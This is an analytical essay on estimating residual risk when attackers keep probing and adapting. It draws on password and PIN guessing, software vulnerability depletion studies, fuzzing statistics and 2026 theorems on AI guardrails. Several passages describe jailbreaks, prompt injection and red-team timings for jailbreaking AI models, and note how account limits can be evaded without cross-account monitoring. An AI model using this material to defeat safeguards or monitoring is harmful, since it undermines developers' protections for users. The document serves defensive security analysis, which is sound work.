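# Bounding residual risk when attackers can keep probing and adapting

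## What residual risk means when an attacker can keep trying

Residual risk is the expected harm that a system can still cause with all its safeguards and repairs in place. The term comes from general risk management. *Residual risk*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives three definitions, the plainest of which is the portion of risk that remains after security measures have been applied. Engineers can often estimate that portion for a bridge or a power station from the record of past failures. Estimating it is much harder for a system under deliberate attack, because the attackers are searching for whatever failures are left.

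A safeguard is any component meant to stop harmful use or output. In an AI system, it may be training that makes the model refuse certain requests, a monitor that watches conversations, or a classifier (a separate model that judges whether an input or output is harmful). Developers often combine several safeguards into a layered defence, so that an attack must get past all of them and one layer may cover another's weakness.

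Suppose a user asks a chatbot for instructions that its developer has forbidden it to give. The chatbot refuses, but the user keeps rewording the request and gets the instructions on the fortieth wording. The developer finds out and blocks that wording. The block may also stop some close variants, but the developer still doesn't know how many other wordings would have worked or how long the same user would need to find the next one.

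The fortieth wording in this story is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on most harmful questions in a domain. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) testing work, compares it to a recipe, as opposed to a single toxic remark that a model happened to make. In a prompt injection, the attacker tries to redirect a model's actions without talking to it, by hiding instructions in material it reads, such as a web page. Developers look for all of these by red teaming, which means making authorised attempts to break a system to find its weaknesses.

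### Accidents and adaptive attackers

Ordinary faults occur regardless of where a system is weak. Schneider, in *Schneider on Security*, attributes component failures to natural events such as earthquakes, thunderstorms and stray alpha particles hitting computer chips, at rates nobody controls. But engineers can measure those rates and expect them to hold. If inputs arrive at random, a flaw that one input in a billion would trigger hardly matters.

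An input that defeats the defence matters a great deal once somebody is looking for it. An adaptive attacker sees how the defence responds and changes the next attempt. Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* contrasts "Murphy's" computer, which goes wrong by bad luck, with a computer under hostile control, whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Schneier's foreword to *Security Engineering* adds that the adversary makes things fail again and again. Unlike a storm, a thief who has found a way in can be expected to return because the last attempt worked.

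Anderson and Needham took their evidence from cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which computers identify one another. Although these protocols are only two to five messages long, researchers kept finding errors in well-known ones years after publication. In 1994, Abadi noticed that a protocol Denning and Sacco had proposed in 1982 allowed the recipient of a message to impersonate the sender. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, had already explained that such errors stay hidden because normal use does not include attempts at improper access, so nobody notices the paths that would permit it. Years of trouble-free operation are therefore poor evidence about attacks, even though they are good evidence about accidents.

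### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The attempt then fails with chance 1 − p. If attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, and the chance of at least one success is what is left over:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a safeguard stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts, each attempt has a p = 0.1% chance of success. The chance of at least one success reaches 50% after about 693 attempts. After 1,000 attempts it is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, and after 10,000 it is over 99.99%. To hold that chance to 1%, the developer would need p to be about one in 100,000 for 1,000 attempts, or about one in a million for 10,000 attempts.

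For this reason, an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked targets on which an attack succeeds, means little without the number of attempts allowed. An ASR of 0.1% at one attempt and an ASR of 63% at a thousand can describe the same system. The attacker budget is the attempts, time, money or accounts that an attacker can use. Here it is only the number of attempts, n.

The formula rests on four assumptions, and they do not all err in the same direction.

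When attempts aren't independent, the formula can overstate or understate the risk. If the attacker sends the same message 1,000 times to a system that always gives the same answer, the chance of success stays at 0.1%, as if there had been one attempt. Close variants of one message behave somewhat like this, so the formula overstates their risk. It understates the risk from an attacker who never repeats a failed guess. For example, a random four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities, so 10,000 different guesses are certain to find it, but the formula gives only a 63% chance.

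A constant p is also unlikely. If a model's safeguards always hold on ninety-nine of a hundred forbidden questions but fail on 10% of attempts at the other, the average is again 0.1%. An attacker who needs the answer to one particular question, and has no reason to expect it to be the weak one, has at most a 1% chance of success however many attempts they make, far below the formula's 63%. An attacker who would accept an answer to any of the hundred has a 65% chance after ten attempts at each, slightly above the formula's figure. The same average can therefore hide very different risks, depending on what the attacker wants. Over time, p also falls when the developer fixes a weakness and may rise again when someone invents a new technique.

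The formula assumes that attackers learn nothing, which is false by definition for adaptive attackers, so it understates the risk they pose. In the example just given, an attacker who discovers which question is weak will use it for every later attempt, which raises p for that attacker from 0.1% to 10%. From then on, 44 attempts are enough for a 99% chance of success.

Lockout has the opposite effect, making the formula overstate what an attacker can achieve with one account. If the operator closes an account after 100 failures, n stops at 100, and the chance of success with p = 0.1% is about 9.5%. With ten accounts, the attacker is back to 1,000 attempts and a 63% chance, unless the operator notices that the accounts belong together. A per-account limit therefore does little without batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions or accounts rather than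 within one. Since these errors do not reliably cancel, evaluators need to measure how success grows with attempts on a real model rather than calculate it from the formula.

### Every attack against one success

An attacker needs only one attack that works, so the defender has to cover them all. Saltzer and Schroeder describe the objective of a secure system, preventing all unauthorised use, as a negative kind of requirement. They argue that to prove a system meets it, one must show that its designers anticipated every possible threat. They also reported that penetration exercises on a large number of general-purpose systems had all ended with users able to obtain information they had no right to.

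An attacker can defeat a system that is mostly protected. Anderson and Needham describe a prepayment electricity meter whose designers protected the value stored on the customer's token but left another item on the same token unprotected. The protection on the value worked, but it didn't reduce the loss because forged tokens could still keep a meter running almost for ever.

The size of the asymmetry depends on the attack surface, the set of all inputs or interactions through which someone could attack the system. For image classifiers, researchers spent a decade on a deliberately small version of the problem, in which the attacker may change each pixel only by a small fixed amount. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that even this "toy" problem remained largely unsolved, and that language models have no comparable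 limit, so any text of any length might work as an attack. Defenders also lack a good automatic way to search for the worst case, since human experts were still finding stronger attacks than optimisation methods did.

In discussing fail-safe defaults, Saltzer and Schroeder noted that a mechanism that lists what it permits tends to fail by blocking something legitimate, which users quickly report. If it instead lists what it forbids, it tends to fail by letting something through, which may go unnoticed. A general-purpose chatbot is largely of this second kind, because its value lies in answering almost anything. Ordinary users are therefore least likely to report its worst errors to the developer.

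The asymmetry has limits. An attacker facing a layered defence must pass every layer in the same attempt, and may have to do so without attracting attention. Some researchers also hold that making failure improbable is security enough, even if nobody can make it impossible. Rando and colleagues are sceptical of this view. They accept that newer models may resist the average attack better, but argue that resistance to the worst case has barely improved, and that complicated, secret defences prevent outsiders from checking the gains. Their caution about checking seems right, but a low probability of failure can still be worth having. Whether a one-in-a-thousand chance is tolerable depends on how many people will try, how much money or effort each attempt takes, and how much harm one success would do.

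### Four things a bound can limit

These considerations can be put in one expression. For each attacker i with budget b, let P be the chance of success within that budget and H the expected harm if the attacker succeeds. The residual risk is then the sum over all attackers:

R = Σ P_i(b_i) × H_i

A bound on R can come from limiting different parts of this sum. The strongest claim is that no successful attack exists, which sets P to zero whatever the budget. This claim needs a certificate, which is a proof that no attack within a stated limit succeeds (or, in a weaker form, that success is rarer than a stated rate). The proof does not cover attacks outside that limit.

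A second kind of bound allows that successful attacks exist and limits the chance of finding one within a given budget. The formula for repeated attempts is the simplest case. A third kind sets a minimum on the money or time an attack takes. A determined attacker may still get through eventually, but the minimum is more than most attackers can or will spend. This lowers R by reducing the number of people with a large enough b. This bound is the most vulnerable to copying, because a universal jailbreak that took one expert weeks to find may take the next person only as long as reading about it.

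The fourth bound limits H and leaves P unchanged. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended that every program operate with only the privileges its job requires, primarily because this limits the damage from an accident or error. An AI assistant with no authority to make payments cannot make one, even if an attacker hides instructions in the text it reads. Saltzer and Schroeder also considered mechanisms that reliably record a compromise without preventing it. If a commander knows that an enemy has seen a tactical plan, the commander can draw up another, making the stolen copy useless. Recording a compromise limits harm only if someone can act before the harm occurs. The two also noted that computer systems rarely used this approach because a clever attacker can erase the record.

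### Work factor and the limited guess

Security engineers have long called the third bound the work factor. It is the effort needed to circumvent a mechanism, which the designer compares with the resources of a potential attacker. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated it with a four-letter password, which has 26^4 = 456,976 possibilities. Someone typing one every five seconds would need about 26 days to try them all, so the password might be adequate against that person. A computer that tries a million a second would finish in under half a second.

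A designer who cannot raise the effort each guess takes can limit the number of guesses instead. *A birthday present every eleven wallets?*, by Bonneau, Preibusch and Anderson, calculates the effect for bank cards. Banks normally lock a card after three wrong PINs, but cash machines and shop payments use separate counters, so a thief with a card reader can typically make six guesses. If PINs are ranked from most to least common, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the best possible chance of success in β guesses is p₁ + p₂ + … + p_β. For random PINs each term is 1/10,000, so six guesses succeed 0.06% of the time.

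Customers do not choose at random. No collection of real banking PINs was public, so Bonneau and colleagues built a model from leaked four-digit sequences and phone unlock codes, and adjusted it with a survey of card holders. The results are therefore estimates, but the differences between them are large:

| What the thief faces | Success in 3 guesses | Success in 6 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Random PIN | 0.03% | 0.06% |
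| Customer-chosen PIN | 1.44% | 1.94% |
| Customer-chosen, bank forbids 100 common PINs | 0.12% | 0.24% |
| Customer-chosen, thief knows the birth date | 5.52% | 8.23% |
| Same, bank forbids 100 common PINs | 5.11% | 5.63% |

The limit on guesses is the same in every row. Knowing the victim's birth date raises the thief's chance of success within six guesses more than a hundredfold over the random case, and 99% of those asked carried their birth date in their wallet or purse. Forbidding common PINs works well against a thief who knows nothing about the victim but rather badly against one who knows something. A cap on attempts therefore bounds the risk only when combined with an assumption about how well informed each attempt is.

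NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* allows at most 100 consecutive failures on an account before the operator must disable that means of logging in. The limit was chosen with a six-digit code in mind, which 100 blind guesses have about a 0.01% chance of matching. But operators are also advised to disregard earlier failures once the rightful owner logs in, so the limit doesn't cap the total number of failures over the account's lifetime. The limit for a PIN that unlocks a device is 10 consecutive failures.

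Passwords and PINs suit this kind of calculation because the designer knows how many possibilities there are. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that many protection mechanisms have no such number. An attacker can defeat them only indirectly, for instance by searching for an error in the implementation, and it is very hard to estimate reliably how long that search will take. Jailbreaking a language model is this kind of search, so the time it will take is also hard to estimate.

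Evaluators can time how long people take to jailbreak a model. Davies reported that his AISI team needed about 10 minutes for one model and over seven hours for another released six months later, a roughly fortyfold increase. He called the measure rough and added that the team had jailbroken every model it had tested. The 10-minute result relied on an attack that was already public, so it reflects what the attackers knew beforehand as well as the strength of the safeguards. The time also varied within a single model, from around five hours for a narrow class of biological misuse requests to about 10 minutes for other harmful categories.

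Such timings are useful for comparing safeguards, but they give only an upper bound on the work factor. A success after seven hours shows that seven hours were enough for that team. The developer needs to know the least time in which anyone could succeed, and a faster attacker, or one with a better starting point, may lower the upper bound at any time.

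## Whether fixing software vulnerabilities uses up the supply

Software developers have been finding and fixing security flaws for decades, so software has the longest record of how repairs affect residual risk. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its owner forbids, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of one. If a program contains a fixed number of vulnerabilities and every fix removes one for good, the supply shrinks. Whether it shrinks fast enough to hinder an attacker depends on how many vulnerabilities there are and whether the attacker and the developer tend to find the same ones.

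### One attacker against ten million hours of testing

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson illustrates this problem with invented numbers. He supposes that a large product such as Windows 2000 has 1,000,000 bugs, and that a tester would run into each one about once in 1,000,000,000 hours. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer and steal a list of informers. He has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who has to stop him, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and the help of allied governments, which together give him 10,000,000 hours of testing a year.

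With a million bugs that each turn up once in a billion hours, a tester finds one about every 1,000 hours, so Paddy finds about one a year. Anderson writes that Brian finds 100,000 in the same year and has a 10% chance of having found Paddy's bug. But at one bug per 1,000 hours, Brian's ten million hours of testing would find only 10,000 bugs, or 1% of the total, so his chance is about 1%. The error makes Anderson's argument look weaker than it is.

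If testers come across bugs at random, the chance that h hours of testing have turned up one particular bug is

1 − e^(−h/M)

where M is the average time it takes to run into that bug, here a billion hours. The total number of bugs, N, does not appear in the formula. It matters a great deal to Paddy, who is content with any bug and needs only M/N = 1,000 hours on average to find one. Brian needs to find the same bug as Paddy, and even a billion hours, a million times Paddy's effort, would give him only a 63% chance. For a 99% chance he would need about 4.6 billion hours, or 460 years at his present rate.

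In Anderson's example, Brian's fixes barely slow down Paddy, the attacker. After Brian's first year, 990,000 bugs remain, so Paddy's next one takes about 1,010 hours to find instead of 1,000. Anderson says that Brian will have found Paddy's first bug after ten years, by which time Paddy will have nine more. That overstates Brian's chances if the search is random. Even at the 10% a year in Anderson's text, Brian has a 63% chance of finding the first bug within ten years and at most about a 1% chance of finding all ten. At 1% a year, his chance of finding the first bug in that time is below 10%.

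Anderson considers what might reduce the advantage that Paddy, the attacker, has over Brian, the defender. If only 1% of the bugs matter for security, Paddy needs 100,000 hours to find each useful one. He must then recruit a hundred volunteers or trade information with other groups, but this is still far less work than Brian has to do. A single change might also remove many bugs at once. If half of the critical bugs are stack overflows, a common kind of memory error, a new compiler might eliminate them all. Such a change has a 50% chance of removing Paddy's bug, even though nobody on Brian's side knows the bug exists, compared with a 1% chance from a year of testing and fixing.

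The last option is to make the security-critical part of the system so small that testers can find all its bugs. Engineers had understood this since the early 1970s, but Anderson doubted that vendors would do it. A small, strict core makes applications harder to write, and a vendor who wants to dominate a market needs to please developers.

### Whether reports become rarer

Anderson's figure of a million bugs was illustrative. Nobody can count undiscovered vulnerabilities, so researchers have looked for indirect evidence. If fixing vulnerabilities depletes the supply, new reports about the same code should become rarer as it ages.

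In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla looked for this decline in ICAT, NIST's public index of vulnerabilities. He selected widely reported programs with known release dates from the May 2003 edition, which gave him 1,391 vulnerabilities after cleaning. He first followed four releases from the day they came out: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. He fitted trend lines to the number of new vulnerabilities per quarter and found no statistically significant decline in any of the four. He then grouped the vulnerabilities by the year they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, and found a clear decline only for 1999.

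Pooling all the data did produce a downward curve. Rescorla distrusted it because the record stops in 2003, so a program that was three years old by then could not have any ten-year-old vulnerabilities in it. This alone makes old vulnerabilities look rare. On the most favourable reading, the curve gives vulnerabilities a half-life of a few years. Rescorla gives the half-life as about 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another, and his fitted constant implies 2.8.

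The same curve implies a total supply of 1,521 vulnerabilities, in which case people had already found more than 90% of them. But Rescorla could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, which would mean the supply was so large that fixing vulnerabilities did not visibly reduce it. His data therefore put no useful bound on how many remained.

Ozment and Schechter replied in 2006 with *Milk or Wine*, which used a smaller and more carefully dated set of vulnerabilities. They chose OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority, reasoning that if even it showed no improvement, less careful projects presumably wouldn't either. They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005 and searched earlier versions of the source code by hand to find when each had first appeared.

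Of the 140 vulnerabilities, 87 were already in the code when the study began. Reports of these old vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. Ozment and Schechter then tried seven models that engineers use to predict failures in ageing software. Only one fitted acceptably. By its estimate, people had found 67.6% of the old vulnerabilities, and the rate of new reports fell from one every three weeks at the start of the study to about one every six weeks by the end.

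If the 67.6% figure is accurate, about 42 old vulnerabilities remained undiscovered after seven and a half years of work by an unusually careful team. The decline was also slow. Half of the old vulnerabilities that were found took at least 2.6 years to find. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, initially estimated a faster decline for OpenBSD. A note on that paper now refers readers to the larger data set, in which depletion starts later and is slower.

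Ozment and Schechter suggested that Rescorla found little depletion because his data source, ICAT, may omit older versions that a vulnerability also affects. But Rescorla had considered this error and argued that it would make depletion look faster than it was, so it does not readily explain his result. It seems at least as likely that OpenBSD really was different. Its developers looked for flaws in old code, and a decline there does not show that Windows NT was improving too.

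Neither study measured how hard people were searching. A falling count may mean that few vulnerabilities remain, or that researchers have lost interest in the old code. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and found that the number of people committing fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes. This could be because more people find and fix more flaws, or because managers assign more people when more reports arrive.

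This gap is a serious problem for estimates of residual risk, because an adaptive attacker will search the code themselves. If nobody is examining the code, a low rate of vulnerability reports gives little assurance against an attacker who starts to examine it.

Later data covering a longer period suggest that fixing vulnerabilities does deplete the supply in old code. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) extended the OpenBSD series to 2020, with 263 vulnerabilities, and added 1,630 from Firefox between 2011 and 2020. In both programs, known vulnerabilities per line of code declined overall. The rate in newly added code rose and fell without a steady trend, so the improvement came from the inherited code and does not show that developers began writing safer code.

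Some of the apparent improvement may arise because there has been less time to find newer flaws. In OpenBSD, the median buffer overflow (a memory error in which data spill beyond the space set aside for them) lasted 1,073 days if it entered the code before 2011 and 603 days if it entered later. But a flaw introduced in 2015 could have lasted at most five years by the time the data ended, so the second figure leaves out long-lived flaws from recent years. Shi and colleagues similarly warn that the latest releases look safer partly because people have had less time to find their flaws.

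### How long an undisclosed exploit lasts

Public reports omit vulnerabilities that their finders keep secret. Anderson explained why an intelligence agency might keep one secret. If an American agency found a way into Windows 2000, reporting it to Microsoft would protect 250 million Americans, but keeping quiet would allow operations against 500 million Europeans and Japanese. The agency would also get credit for its own successes, while its superiors would probably not learn of foreign successes against Americans.

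A collection of such secrets allows a more direct test of Anderson's example, because it shows how often outsiders find the particular bug an attacker already holds. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report for the policy institute RAND, uses a collection obtained from a group of vulnerability researchers that it calls BUSBY. The collection contained more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016 for zero-day vulnerabilities, meaning those with no public fix. More than half were still unknown to the public.

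Exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years after initial discovery, but about a quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic of a vulnerability that predicted whether its life would be long or short. After a year, others had discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities in a given stockpile. Once a researcher had found a suitable vulnerability, developing a working exploit took a median of 22 days, far less time than most exploits remained usable.

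The 5.7% is of the same order as the chances in Anderson's example. If it held steady, an attacker who started with ten exploits would still have between five and six of them after ten years, even without looking for more. But the rate may not be steady. If exploits disappeared at a constant rate and lasted 6.9 years on average, about 13.5% would disappear each year, more than twice the reported figure, so the two results cannot both come from the same constant rate. In a 2017 conference panel, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, Herr, Ablon and colleagues cautioned that the time interval a researcher examines can change the rediscovery percentage significantly.

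The 5.7% figure also leaves out rediscoveries that stayed secret. If a second intelligence agency found one of the same vulnerabilities and kept it, the exploit would still count as alive. The true rate of rediscovery could be well above that figure, and nobody outside the agencies can say by how much. The collection also comes from a single source, and another group with other skills and targets might hold exploits with longer or shorter lives. For a defender, though, the rate of public rediscovery is more useful than the true rate, because a second attacker who keeps a flaw secret does nothing to get it fixed.

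### What testing can say about the next test

A developer who cannot count the remaining flaws can still ask how likely further testing is to show something new. In fuzzing, a machine runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and records what happens. Böhme and colleagues have applied to it a statistical tool named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next test shows a behaviour not seen before is

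f₁ / n

where n is the number of tests so far and f₁ is the number of behaviours that have appeared exactly once.

Of the n tests, exactly f₁ showed a behaviour that none of the others did. If the next test is drawn in the same way as the earlier ones, it should be about as likely as each of them was to show something the others did not, which gives a probability of about f₁/n.

If a million tests have revealed thousands of behaviours, three of which appeared exactly once, the estimated chance that the next test reveals a new behaviour is 3 in 1,000,000. If none of the behaviours so far was a vulnerability, this is also an estimated ceiling on the chance that the next test triggers one, since any vulnerability would be a new behaviour. The actual chance is probably lower, because most new behaviours will be harmless. The ceiling depends on recording behaviours in enough detail. If the record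 groups a dangerous behaviour with a harmless one, a test can trigger a vulnerability that doesn't count as new.

This is an estimate, not a certificate. A count as small as three is largely a matter of luck, and another million similar tests could easily have produced one or five. The estimate also applies only to a single test. At 3 in a million per test, the formula for repeated attempts gives a 95% chance of at least one new behaviour in the next million tests. An attacker who can run as many tests as the developer will therefore probably see something the developer did not.

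The estimate also assumes that the next input comes from the same source as the earlier ones, but an attacker can choose inputs differently. A flaw might appear only when one field of a file holds a particular value out of about 4.3 billion. A fuzzer that fills the field at random has roughly a 0.02% chance of hitting that value in a million tests. Its Good–Turing estimate may be accurate about the fuzzer's next input, but someone who reads the program and notices the special value needs only one attempt. Brian's figure of a billion hours per bug has the same weakness, because it describes how long a bug takes to turn up under his kind of testing.

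Modern fuzzers create a further difficulty because they use earlier results to choose new inputs. When an input reaches a new part of the program, the fuzzer keeps it and tries many variations on it. This finds flaws faster, but the tests are no longer independent draws from a fixed distribution. The variations soon trigger the new behaviour a second time, which removes it from f₁ and lowers the estimate. At the same time, they may give access to code that earlier inputs could hardly reach, which would raise the real chance of a discovery.

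In the example, suppose the millionth test opens such a region, half of all later tests explore it, and one in 1,000 of those shows something new. The real chance is now at least 1 in 2,000, more than 160 times the estimate of 3 in a million. An estimate that averages over the whole campaign can be too low just when the fuzzer has made progress. A developer can reduce the error by taking the final set of inputs, switching off the learning and running a fresh batch of tests from that fixed starting point. The result applies only to that way of testing, and an attacker can still search differently.

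### What a large increase in testing would do

AI systems that search code for vulnerabilities could supply far more testing than Brian had. This has revived the hope that developers might find and fix nearly all the flaws in a finite program. Anderson's model can show what that would require. Suppose the program never changes, fixes are immediate and perfect, and both sides search at random. The table gives the expected number of bugs that Paddy knows about and Brian has not yet fixed, using the corrected arithmetic.

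| Testing hours per year | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddy 1,000, Brian 10 million | 1 | 4.8 | 9 |
| Paddy 100,000, Brian 10 million | 99 | 476 | 904 |
| Paddy 100,000, Brian 1 billion | 37 | 3.4 | 0.05 |
| Paddy 1,000, Brian 1 billion | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.0005 |

When both sides do a hundred times as much testing, Brian eventually wins. He now tests for more than a billion hours a year, enough to find most of the remaining bugs annually, and within seven years Paddy can expect to hold less than one. At Brian's old rate of testing, Paddy's stock would still have been growing. So, in principle, defenders who test enough can find nearly all the bugs in a program that doesn't change. The early years are worse than before, however, because Paddy holds 37 open bugs after the first year instead of one. If Paddy alone has the new testing tools for that year,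 he holds 99.

AI systems may not search for vulnerabilities at random. Rescorla pointed out that if people always found vulnerabilities in the same order, one researcher would soon find whatever another had found. Two copies of the same AI system, given the same code, may well search in a similar order. This would help a developer who runs the system before releasing the program, because the flaws an attacker's copy is most likely to find would already be fixed. It would help much less against an attacker with a newer system or a different way of using it. The rediscovery rates of 2002 to 2016 come from human researchers, so they are weak evidence about either case.

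Finding a bug helps only if somebody also fixes it. In Anderson's story, Brian sends Microsoft so many reports that the company starts to ignore him. At the corrected rate, he sends 10,000 reports a year, or 27 a day. With a billion hours, he would find about 632,000 bugs in the first year, or more than 1,700 a day. People would have to check the reports and test the repairs unless machines could also do that reliably.

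#### New code

A defender can provably cover a finite attack surface, but developers rarely stop changing a program, and new features add to the surface. In the OpenBSD study, 53 of the 140 vulnerabilities were in code written after the study began, although at least 61% of the lines in the final version were unchanged since the first.

New code keeps the supply of bugs from running out. Suppose that developers add 50,000 bugs a year to Anderson's program while Brian tests for a billion hours a year. The number of bugs then settles at about 50,000, because at that level he removes bugs as fast as new ones arrive. Paddy, who tests for 100,000 hours a year, finds about five a year. Each stays open for about a year on average, so he can expect to hold around five at any time. Brian can lower the total by testing more, provided the extra testing covers new code as well as old. He can also test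 new code before release, when Paddy cannot yet reach it, or persuade the developers to add less code.

#### Flawed fixes

The calculations so far also assume that every repair works. Rescorla made the same assumption and noted that it favoured the case for finding vulnerabilities. Ozment and Schechter allowed for faulty fixes in their OpenBSD data. They wanted the date of discovery, so they treated a vulnerability as ending at the first attempt to repair it. Their count therefore measures how quickly people found flaws, and the code may have stayed vulnerable after the recorded end date.

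Even a small failure rate matters when there are many fixes. If one in twenty of Brian's 632,000 first-year repairs did not work, more than 31,000 bugs would remain open though he had recorded them as closed. Paddy might also find these bugs more easily than the rest, since a published fix shows him where to look. Changes that remove a whole class of errors, such as Anderson's compiler, are attractive partly because they need far fewer separate repairs.

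#### Slow installation

A correct fix protects only the users who install it. Shi and colleagues distinguish the date a developer releases a patch from the date a user installs it, which may be much later. They had no data to study installation dates. Rescorla, drawing on earlier measurements, reported that substantial numbers of machines remained vulnerable months after disclosure. Owners patched faster when attackers were already exploiting a flaw heavily, as happened during the Code Red worm.

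This delay led Rescorla to question whether disclosing a vulnerability helps at all. Let C_pub be the cost of the break-ins that follow once everyone knows about the flaw, and C_priv the extra cost if a criminal finds it first and uses it in secret. If p is the chance that a criminal would otherwise have found it, disclosure reduces the expected cost only when

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret use of a vulnerability would add a tenth to the damage from public use, the probability of rediscovery, p, has to exceed 91% for finding and publishing it to reduce the expected damage. Rescorla thought rediscovery was much less likely than that for most vulnerabilities. He concluded that the evidence did not show that finding and publishing them was worth the effort, but he did not call it harmful.

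Under Rescorla's inequality, disclosure becomes worthwhile if AI systems make rediscovery likely, because p then rises towards one and keeping quiet only postpones the harm. Automatic updates also make disclosure worthwhile at a lower p, because installing fixes quickly reduces C_pub, although Rescorla warned that a fast worm released shortly after disclosure could still do great damage. A company that runs its software on its own servers has the shortest delay, since it can install a fix once and protect every user at once.

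## Two theorems on repairing AI safeguards

Years of fixing can slowly reduce the number of flaws in old software. Two mathematical papers from 2026 seem to disagree about whether developers can do the same for AI safeguards. Vassilev (2026), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that every finite set of safeguards leaves some prompt that defeats it. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove that a developer who keeps repairing safeguards after successful attacks on a finite surface will eventually close off all such attacks, if three conditions hold. The conclusions are compatible because Vassilev considers fixed safeguards, while Majumdar and Chavan let them change. The remaining risk depends on how hard the open attacks are to find, which neither paper measures.

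### Vassilev's argument

In a May 2026 article in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, builds on the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that no finite set of axioms can prove every true statement of mathematics. If mathematicians add an unprovable statement as a new axiom, the larger system still has unprovable truths. In NIST's announcement of the article, Vassilev applies the same reasoning to AI, with safeguards in place of axioms, and concludes that "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts".

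The article assumes an organisation whose policy forbids certain prompts, and an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. Infinitely many prompts are forbidden, because adding harmless text to a forbidden prompt produces a longer one that is still forbidden. Vassilev represents the safeguards as a checker, a program that receives a statement with a proposed proof and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof verifies it.

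His proof uses Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's theorem, which concerns the length of the shortest program that prints a given text. For a large number n, the statement "every program that prints x is longer than n" is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts x. This is because there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, but only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each prints at most one prompt.

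Suppose the checker accepted a proof of this statement for some x. Someone could then write a program that searches through all prompts and proofs until the checker accepts one, and prints that prompt. The program needs about log₂ n bits to store the number n, plus a fixed amount of code. For large n it is far shorter than n, yet it prints a prompt that supposedly has no program that short. This contradiction means the checker never accepts such a proof, although the statement is true of infinitely many prompts. The thirteen-word phrase "the smallest whole number that nobody can name in fewer than twenty words" creates a similar puzzle, because it would itself name that number.

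From this result Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

### How far the analogy with Gödel carries

That last step does not follow. The checker cannot prove that x has no short program, but a safeguard can block x without any information about the programs that print it. It only has to recognise x as forbidden, and the proof does not produce a forbidden prompt that a safeguard fails to recognise. Vassilev mentions "x is an adversarial prompt" as an example of a statement that a checker might have to verify, but his proof uses the statement about program length.

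Consider a policy that shows the gap, in which an organisation forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb". There are infinitely many such prompts and Chaitin's argument applies to them, but a few lines of code can block them all. This filter would be a poor defence, since it would block questions about bath bombs and allow requests for explosives that avoid the word. Those requests don't violate the policy as written, because the policy doesn't match what the organisation wants to prevent.

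Vassilev's better argument for expecting such faults is that language is ambiguous. A request to explain how people break bank encryption could come from a historian, an academic cryptographer or a thief. Rules that judge only the text have to treat all three alike, which an attacker can exploit. This is a good reason to expect gaps in any fixed set of safeguards, and it fits the record of successful jailbreaks. But the argument rests on experience with language, and Gödel's theorem does nothing to strengthen it.

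The article's second theorem covers real systems, which limit the length of a prompt, so the number of possible prompts is finite. If the policy settles every case, a complete list of forbidden prompts exists in principle, and a filter that uses the list would be perfect. Vassilev correctly points out that there aren't enough resources on Earth to test every prompt that fits in a modern system, but the obstacle is the size of the task, not any incompleteness in the rules.

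Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) address blocking directly in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. They consider a filter on a model's outputs and assume that the model could produce any text. They prove that a perfect filter, which blocks every forbidden output and no permitted one, is possible if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always determine whether a text violates it. Such an algorithm can serve as the filter, and any perfect filter is itself such an algorithm. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would ever perform some harmful action when run is not, because no algorithm can determine for every program what it will eventually do.

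When a policy is undecidable, every filter misjudges infinitely many outputs, but the developer can choose which kind of mistake it makes. A filter that blocks everything stops every forbidden output. A less drastic filter can do so too, but it will still block infinitely many permitted outputs. The theorem therefore limits how safe and useful a filter can be at the same time, but it does not show that an attack must succeed. Amer and colleagues also stress that it sets no minimum on the average error. Even infinitely many mistakes may be too rare for ordinary users to encounter, though an adaptive attacker will search for them.

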